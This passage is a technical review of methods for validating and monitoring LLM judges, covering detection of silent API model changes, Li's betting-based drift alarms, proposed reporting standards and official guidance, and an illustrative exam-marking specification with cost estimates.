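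Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* therefore presents a test that uses only the model's output. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely start of the reply. At temperature 0, small rounding differences make the reply alternate between the two. After even a slight change to the model, the same one usually appears every time.

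One such prompt isn't enough, because if the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same one three times in a row 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³). Chauvin and colleagues used five prompts, and the chance of this happening on all five is about 0.1%. They sent each prompt three times a day to 53 endpoints for 23 days, and counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days. Eight endpoints changed, and one of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one.

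These rates may not apply to the models that most teams use as judges, because most of the 53 endpoints were cheap. The four-day rule also excludes brief faults. Another option for open-weight models is to compare the API with an authentic copy that the tester runs locally, as Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*.

All these tests detect changes in the model's output, which may not affect its scores. New hardware could change the reply to "x" and leave every verdict the same. A team that gets an alert still has to check whether its judge now scores differently, and whether that explains the change on its dashboard.

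### Li's two alarms

Li addresses this with two parallel alarms. The main alarm monitors the product. A cheap judge scores every new item, a strong judge scores a random 30%, and the strong judge's scores are used to correct the cheap judge's. The alarm sounds when there is enough evidence that the average score for some combination of topic and criterion has fallen more than 0.05 below normal on a 0-to-1 scale.

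The second alarm monitors the strong judge, using anchor items that people have already scored:

1. Before monitoring starts, the strong judge scores every anchor. For each criterion, the team calculates the rescaled gap $g = (y - h + 1)/2$, where $y$ is the judge's score and $h$ is the human label, both from 0 to 1. The average gap is the baseline, $q_0$.
2. After every fifth new item, the current judge re-scores one anchor chosen at random, which gives a new gap.
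3. For each criterion, the monitor updates one running bet that the judge has become stricter and another that it has become more lenient.
4. The anchor alarm sounds when any of these bets has grown enough.

If people gave an anchor 0.75 and the judge gives it 0.50, the gap is (0.50 − 0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.375. A gap of 0.5 means the judge and the people agree. The judge doesn't have to agree with people, because the monitor compares each new gap with the judge's own baseline.

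The bets work like gambling with an imaginary stake of 1. Each new gap multiplies the stake on "stricter" by

$$e = 1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g)$$

and the stake on "more lenient" by the same expression with the sign of the bracket reversed. The size of the bet, $\lambda$, can depend only on earlier gaps, and a cap prevents the stake from going below zero. If the judge hasn't changed, $g$ equals $q_0$ on average, so the expected multiplier is 1 and neither bet has an advantage. Statisticians call the running stake an e-process.

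By Ville's inequality, a fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a 1/100 chance of ever reaching 100. Because this bound covers the whole sequence of bets, the team can check the stake on a dashboard after every anchor without raising the false-alarm rate.

### From a 0.1 budget to an alarm after 475 items

Suppose there are five criteria and the team accepts a 10% chance of ever getting a false anchor alarm. Each criterion has two bets, one for each direction, so there are ten bets and each can have a 1% chance of a false alarm. The alarm threshold is therefore 10/0.1 = 100.

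Suppose the judge starts scoring every anchor 0.1 lower on one criterion. If the baseline was 0.5 for every anchor, each gap falls to 0.45. With $\lambda = 1$, each anchor multiplies the "stricter" stake by 1.05. The stake is about 98 after 94 anchors and 103 after 95, so the alarm sounds at the 95th. With one anchor after every five new items, the alarm sounds 475 new items after the change.

Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, which slows the stake's growth. If the multiplier alternates between 1.25 and 0.85, it still averages 1.05, but two anchors together multiply the stake by only 1.0625. The alarm then takes 152 anchors, or 760 items. When the shift is small compared with the variation between anchors, halving it roughly quadruples the number of re-scored anchors the monitor needs.

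### Why the anchor alarm has to be fast

Changes to the product can't affect the frozen anchors, so if only the product gets worse, the chance that Li's method attributes the decline to the judge is at most the 10% budget.

A stricter judge lowers the scores of new items as well as anchors, so it can set off the main alarm even though the product hasn't changed. Li therefore waits for a fixed number of items, $W$, after a main alarm before concluding that the product has changed.

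| Main alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Never sounds | Never sounds | None |
| Never sounds | Sounds | Judge |
| Sounds | Sounds before the main alarm, or up to $W$ items after it | Judge |
| Sounds | Sounds later than that, or never | System |

If the main alarm sounds at item 700 and $W$ is 300, the team waits until item 1,000 for the anchor alarm. If the anchor alarm sounds at item 1,100, the team will already have mistaken a change in the judge for a change in the product.

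Li tested this with an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores and a wait of 50 items. With 200 anchors and a re-scoring after every fifth item, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in none of 120 runs on one dataset and 6 of 120 on another. With 50 anchors and a re-scoring after every 20th item, it did so in 98 and 112 runs. A team that makes the main alarm more sensitive without also speeding up the anchor check will make this mistake more often.

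Li's 10% budget limits how often the method attributes a change in the product to the judge. The chance of attributing judge drift to the product has no fixed limit and depends on which alarm is faster. The proofs therefore don't establish the guarantee described in Li's conclusion, that judge drift is "never charged to the system" beyond the budget.

### Results on two datasets

Li tested the method on 1,498 assistant replies from HelpSteer2, with human ratings on five criteria, and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset, with ratings on four. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change began at item 300. The original strong judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In one test, Li replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In another, Li kept the model but gave it a stricter prompt that told it to choose the lower score when in doubt.

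| Change to the judge | Dataset | Shift in average score, by criterion | Runs blamed on the judge | Runs blamed on the product | Median delay, in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | HelpSteer2 | −0.008 to +0.072 | 60 of 60 | 0 | 498 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | TL;DR | +0.031 to +0.071 | 50 of 60 | 0 | 555 |
| Stricter prompt | HelpSteer2 | −0.152 to +0.025 | 110 of 120 | 10 | 370 |
| Stricter prompt | TL;DR | −0.230 to −0.097 | 120 of 120 | 0 | 205 |

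Half of the runs with the stricter prompt also included a real decline in the product, and all of them used a wait of 300 items. With a wait of 50, the method wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product in 29 runs on HelpSteer2 and 5 on TL;DR. The prompt lowered scores more on TL;DR, so the anchor alarm went off sooner there and the right verdict was more likely.

The zeros for Gemini 3.5 Flash are weak evidence about attribution, because the main alarm sounds only when scores fall. The new judge was more lenient on nearly every criterion, so it was unlikely to set off that alarm. Li acknowledges this and treats the stricter prompt as the real test. A lenient judge can also hide a decline. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised helpfulness scores by 0.064, so the product's helpfulness would have to fall by more than about 0.11 before the average score dropped 0.05 below normal.

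The 60 of 60 figure also slightly overstates the detection rate. The rate was 97% in a separate comparison that seems to exclude alarms raised before the change, which suggests that two of the 60 were early false alarms.

The switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Li calls a "silent version bump", deliberately replaced one named model with another from a different product tier. Real silent changes may be smaller. Google has since provided a more realistic example. On 8 October, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

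Small shifts require frequent re-scoring. Li tried three setups on the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Anchors | Re-scoring | Re-scorings after the change | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20th item | 45 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | Every 8th item | About 112 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | Every 5th item | 180 | 100% | 83% |

Li concludes that detecting a subtle change takes about 200 anchors, but Li increased the number of anchors and the frequency of re-scoring together. The judge re-scores one anchor at a time regardless of the set's size, so more frequent re-scoring probably explains most of the improvement. A larger set is still useful because its average shift is more likely to match the shift on the product's own items.

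The method was worse at detecting real declines in the product. When only the product got worse, it gave the right verdict in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR, and attributed the decline to the judge in two runs on each dataset. In most of the remaining runs, neither alarm went off. Performance also depended heavily on the topic and criterion, and the method detected none of the declines in mathematics. A verdict of "none" is therefore not evidence that the product is fine.

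### Why repeated z-tests raise false alarms

A simpler approach is to average the gap over the most recent anchors and run a z-test against the baseline each time a new score arrives. A single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time, but repeated testing raises the risk. If the tests were independent, 14 of them would make a false alarm more likely than not. Tests on overlapping windows aren't independent, so the risk grows more slowly.

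On streams where nothing changed, Li's repeated z-tests gave a false alarm 75% of the time on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR, while the betting method gave one 3% of the time on both. Li calls repeated z-testing the industry default but cites no evidence of how common it is.

The z-tests also detected real changes in the judge much faster, but this speed is of little use to a team that can't tell real alarms from false ones. On HelpSteer2, their median delay for the stricter prompt was 138 items, compared with 370 for the bets.

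Li also tried the Page–Hinkley test, a standard method that adds up deviations from the normal average and raises an alarm when the total is too large. After calibration on 60 streams without drift, it gave few false alarms (8% and 3%) but detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of runs on HelpSteer2 and 40% on TL;DR.

A team that plans to switch judges on a known date doesn't need continuous monitoring. A single paired test, like Sunkavalli's 20-essay check, is simpler, and its 5% error rate is valid because the team runs it once.

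### Cost

At Li's prices, a call costs $0.000195 to the cheap judge and $0.00156 to the strong judge. For 1,000 new items, the monitor makes 1,000 cheap calls ($0.20), 300 strong calls on new items ($0.47) and 200 strong calls on anchors ($0.31). The total is about $0.98, or 63% of the $1.56 it would cost to have the strong judge score everything. Li reports about 64% for this setup, and up to 73% in runs with the longest wait.

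A cheaper version costs 21%, but it re-scores anchors only after every 20th item and misses most declines in the product. These figures exclude the cost of human labels, which came free with the datasets. A team without labels would have to pay people to score 200 anchors on every criterion, which could easily cost more than the judge calls.

### Changes that the anchors miss

The anchor alarm responds only to changes in the average gap. If a new judge is stricter on weak answers and more lenient on strong ones, as Gemma 4 was, the two effects can cancel out. Similarly, Gemini 3.5 Flash changed the average correctness score on HelpSteer2 by only 0.008 but gave a different score from the old judge on 30% of items. Some of that difference may be noise, since Li doesn't report how often either judge disagrees with itself. Li also pools anchors from all topics, so a change that affects only answers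 about code, for example, would be diluted.

Every run replayed saved scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A live judge's scores vary between passes, so a baseline measured in one pass will be slightly off. If repeat scores for an anchor have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 200 anchors has a standard error of about 0.007. This is small compared with the shifts in Li's tests, but the bets accumulate evidence indefinitely, so the error would eventually cause a false alarm. Averaging several passes before monitoring starts would delay that false alarm.

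Li assumes that the human labels remain valid, and warns that if people's standards change, an alarm becomes weaker evidence of judge drift. But a change in human standards can't change the gap unless the judge changes too, so an alarm still means the judge's scores have shifted. Outdated labels only make it harder to tell which version of the judge is better. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically.

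The labels are frozen, so they also cancel out when the monitor compares the average gap with its baseline. A team could therefore detect a change in the judge without labels by comparing each anchor's new score with its old one, as Sunkavalli's check does. This would probably take fewer re-scorings too.

If the judge and the product change together, Li's rule is designed to attribute the change to the judge, because the main alarm relies on a judge that the team no longer trusts. A verdict of "judge" therefore doesn't rule out a change in the product. The team has to recalibrate the judge or go back to the old one, then score the recent items again.

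## Proposals for a standard test and report

Outsiders can't easily interpret a judge's scores unless they know how the team set up and tested the judge. In 2026, several groups proposed what a team should measure and report. Most of the proposals describe a single test and don't specify when to repeat it.

### What each proposal requires

Norman and colleagues propose a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" with five steps to complete before using a judge:

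1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha as the headline figure, alongside any raw agreement.
2. Show each pair in both orders, and report how far the first response's share of wins is from 50%.
3. Run the same items at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the service can't return saved replies.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
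5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The last step has a gap, because a judge with a reliability of 0.94 and a position bias of 0.19 never has to meet the limit. The limit is also loose. DeepSeek V3.2's bias of 0.094 is within it, but if there were no ties, at least 19% of its verdicts must have changed with the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues measured flip rates, and adding them to the protocol would expose this problem. Teams also can't follow the third step exactly with judges that no longer accept a temperature setting, such as Claude Opus 4.8. The protocol doesn't cover change over time, which Norman and colleagues leave to future work.

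The "minimal audit trail" from Yang and colleagues is mostly about disclosure. A report should give the number of valid items and readable verdicts, the treatment of ties, and how the parser handles replies it can't read. It should also give the effects of reversing the order and of padding a response. Reports on juries should include the correlation between errors as well as the number of votes, and reports on debates should include the raw replies and every intermediate verdict.

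Suppose an old and a new judge would each get 80 of 100 items right, but the new one gives unreadable replies on ten items it would have got wrong. If the team drops those items, the new judge's accuracy rises to 89% (80 of 90). Reporting the number of readable verdicts shows that ten are missing. The audit trail also requires paired tests, which suit a comparison of two judge versions, but it doesn't include the model version, the date or a schedule for repeating the tests.

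Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, adapt the datasheet, a document that describes a dataset's origin and intended use, to judges. They define a judge as a combination of six parts: the model weights, chat template, rubric, decoding settings, parser and serving software. Changing any part creates a new judge. They then test three things separately:

- Readable replies: if more than 1% are invalid, they report no result.
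- "Dark current": this is the share of identical pairs in which the judge prefers one copy. The evidence has to show that it is below 5%.
- Usefulness: the judge has to pick the answer that the benchmark labels as better. The lower confidence bound must be at least 75%.

The separate tests matter because a judge that always calls a tie has no dark current but is useless. In a test on 102 answers from RewardBench 2, Qwen2.5-32B never preferred one of two identical copies. With a neutral prompt, it picked the better of two different answers 82.4% of the time. With a stricter prompt to call a tie unless one answer had a material advantage, it did so only 58.8% of the time, so the judge failed the usefulness test.

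Whether the strict prompt is really worse depends on what mistakes cost. Leaving out identical pairs, on which this judge made no errors, Usami and colleagues calculate the expected loss as

$$\lambda_W P(\text{wrong}) + \lambda_T P(\text{tie}) + \lambda_I P(\text{unreadable})$$

where each $\lambda$ is the cost of that outcome. Out of 204 verdicts, the neutral prompt produced 35 wrong choices and 1 tie, while the strict prompt produced 16 wrong choices, 67 ties and 1 unreadable reply. If an unreadable reply costs as much as a wrong choice, the strict prompt is better whenever a tie costs less than about 27% of a wrong choice.

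This definition of a judge also makes clear when a test result stops applying, but Usami and colleagues give no method for detecting an unannounced change to the judge. For a hosted judge, they could check only the model name that the service reported.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, criteria, prototyping, pipeline and evaluation. On the pipeline card, teams record the model version, date of access, settings and full prompts. One question deals with change over time, namely how teams that use a judge in a changing setting will maintain or retire it. The cards include no recommended retesting schedule and no minimum accuracy, so a team could answer every question and still have a poor judge.

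| Proposal | Main measurements | Main disclosures | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | Kappa, position bias, repeatability, two benchmarks | Kappa next to raw agreement | Left to future work |
| Yang and colleagues | Order and padding effects, error correlation | Item counts, ties, parser failures, raw replies from debates | Paired tests between judges, but no schedule |
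| Usami and colleagues | Invalid replies, identical pairs, usefulness | Six parts of the judge, costs of mistakes | Any change creates a new judge, but no way to detect silent changes |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | Validity and reliability, by methods the team chooses | Answers to 45 questions | A maintenance plan, with no set interval |

*JudgeMoE* (2026) recommends stating the score range and how the team extracted the score. Suppose a judge gives a 55% probability to a score of 4 and 45% to a score of 2. With a pass mark of 3.5, the answer passes if the team uses the most likely score, 4, but fails if it uses the expected score, 3.1. The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes an item on whether a study's model evaluated other models' outputs or labelled text that no model had written.

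### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. Another NIST report, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmark scores. It uses results from 22 models to demonstrate a method that often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

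*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and gives more specific advice on judges. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union. It recommends checking a judge against human judgements on a representative sample and considering several judges or rubrics. It also recommends keeping the judge's logs and recording the model version, provider, code version and settings.

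The document sets no minimum level of agreement between graders and people, and no sample size for this check. It says that evaluators should always use the same graders when comparing models or points in time, but it doesn't explain what to do when a provider withdraws the grader. It mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of how they tend to behave, although safety evaluations such as Petri use judges for those tests.

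El Filali and Bedar point out that the EU's AI Act requires some providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act gives little detail about what those protocols should contain.

### Public or private, frozen or refreshed

If test items are public, outsiders can recalculate results and find mistakes, such as the JudgeSense prompt that reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no". But public items may enter a judge's training data, and Usami and colleagues can't rule this out for RewardBench 2. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. Outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the private items, and a team that sends those items to a hosted judge still reveals them to the provider.

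A shared benchmark could have public rules, with half its items public and half private. If a new version of a judge improved much more on the public items than on the private ones, training on the public items would be a likely explanation.

Keeping the test items private doesn't prevent every kind of leak. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes search systems that use a language model to rank results or choose training data. If a similar model then grades those systems, they score well partly because they have learned to imitate the judge. The benchmark therefore also needs human labels or an unrelated judge.

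Frozen items make it possible to compare judges years apart, and Norman and colleagues plan to release all their judgements as a fixed baseline. But labels go out of date, and old items may no longer distinguish between good judges. Kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, but on MT-Bench it stayed between 0.45 and 0.46 for all three.

One remedy is to make the items much harder. El Filali and Bedar cite advice from Ofir Press, who created the coding benchmark SWE-bench, that leading models should score no more than 10% on a new benchmark. This is poor advice for testing judges, because random guessing gets half of two-way comparisons right and most of a judge's work is on ordinary answers.

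Replacing a fraction of the items at a time seems more sensible. Before removing the old items, the maintainers should have the same judge score both the old and new ones to measure how much the difficulty has changed. Some items should stay in the test unchanged as long as their labels remain valid.

### General or specialised, hosted or preserved

A single general benchmark is easy to share and can reveal basic faults, such as a strong preference for the first response, but its average may not apply to a particular task. On 485 RewardBench 2 pairs, a Qwen3.5 judge with the strict prompt chose the labelled answer in 79.7% of verdicts, enough to pass Usami and colleagues' test. On the pairs about following precise instructions, it did so in only 37.7%.

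Chehbouni and colleagues warn that teams often assume earlier studies have validated LLM judges for every task. A general benchmark can rule out bad judges, but a team still needs labelled examples of its own task before relying on a judge.

Choosing between open-weight and hosted judges involves a similar compromise. A team can archive open weights and run them again years later, though it has to preserve the serving software separately. A provider can withdraw a hosted model, but hosted models are often better judges. In Norman and colleagues' tests on JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for Kimi K2.5, the best open-weight judge.

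A team can have a hosted judge make the decisions and an archived open-weight judge score a sample of the same answers. If the provider withdraws the hosted judge, the archived one still gives a rough link between old and new scores. The archived judge shouldn't replace the human labels, because it may misread new kinds of answers.

### An illustrative specification for a pass mark

Suppose a college uses a hosted LLM judge to score written answers to a fixed set of exam questions from 1 to 10, with a pass mark of 6. For each question, examiners have chosen a borderline answer that only just deserves to pass. The following specification is an illustration, not an adopted standard, and its numbers come from published studies where possible.

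| Part | Requirement | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Representative anchors | 200 past answers in their usual mix, each with labels from two examiners | Li used 200 anchors, and the calculation below supports a similar number |
| Clear cases | 24 obvious passes and 24 obvious fails | Twice as many as Zhang and Yang used, because their separation check barely detected Mistral's collapse |
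| Altered copies | 100 anchors, each in a padded, a reformatted and a neutrally reworded version | Soumik found large formatting effects, and the neutral version measures the effect of rewording alone |
| Identical pairs | 100 pairs that the judge should call ties | Similar to the 102 pairs that Usami and colleagues used |
| Repeat runs | Three per anchor and clear case, at the judge's normal settings, over several days | Norman and colleagues require at least three, and agreement can vary from day to day |
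| Order swaps | Both orders whenever the judge compares two answers | MiniMax M2.7, the newest release that Yang and colleagues tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts |
| Version record | The judge's six parts, provider, dates, extraction rule, raw replies and parser failures | A change in any of the six parts can change the scores |
| Retest trigger | Any known change to the judge, an anchor alarm, or three months since the last check | Hosted judges can change without notice, and answers and human standards also change |

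The college should keep the anchors private and use other answers when writing the judge's prompt. The tool from Dev and colleagues could generate some of the altered copies, but people should check that the alterations haven't changed the quality of the answers. With 100 anchors, the test can detect only large effects. For example, if padding changes 8% of pass decisions and neutral rewording changes 5%, the 3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

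Yagubyan found that a single score can be off by about a point, so when an answer scores 5, 6 or 7, the judge compares it with the borderline answer in both orders. The answer passes if it wins both times and fails if it loses both times. Otherwise, an examiner decides. If the judge changes its verdict as often as MiniMax M2.7 does, examiners will see at least one in seven of these close answers.

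Before using the judge, the college checks that no more than 1% of its replies are unreadable and that no more than half the anchors get the same score. It also uses kappa to compare how well the judge agrees with the examiners and how well the examiners agree with each other. It reports wrong passes and wrong fails separately, because correcting a judge's severity can reduce wrong fails but add wrong passes, as happened with Nova Lite.

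When a new version arrives, it scores the same anchors. The college keeps the old pass mark only if the 95% interval for the change in pass rate lies within 5 points of zero in both directions. This margin is a policy choice. If the versions make different decisions on a share $d$ of $n$ anchors, and the changes are about equally common in each direction, the interval extends roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{d/n}$$

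on either side of the estimate. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 12.5% of Zhang and Yang's anchors. At that rate, the interval extends 4.9 points each way with 200 anchors and 10 points with Zhang and Yang's 48.

Even 200 anchors make this a strict test, because a new version that disagrees that often will pass the test only if its pass rate has barely changed. A college that wants an interval of 2.5 points each way needs about 770 anchors. If the new judge fails but its decisions match the examiners' labels at least as well as the old judge's did, the college can still use it and set a new pass mark. If they match less well, the college should keep the old judge while it is still available, or have examiners mark the answers.

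To detect silent changes, the college uses Li's betting method with a 10% limit on false alarms and re-scores one anchor after every five new answers. This was the most reliable of the three setups Li tried. A weekly t-test on 20 answers would be simpler, but it would probably raise at least one false alarm a year.

Every three months, examiners also label 100 new answers without seeing the judge's scores, and relabel some of the anchors. These labels can reveal changes in the answers or in the examiners' standards, which the frozen anchors alone can't.

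The initial test takes about 1,340 judge calls, including 200 to compare 100 close answers with borderline ones in both orders. The calls would cost about $2 at the price Li paid for a strong judge, or more if the answers are long. The human work would cost far more, because two examiners spending five minutes on each of 248 answers would need about 41 hours between them.
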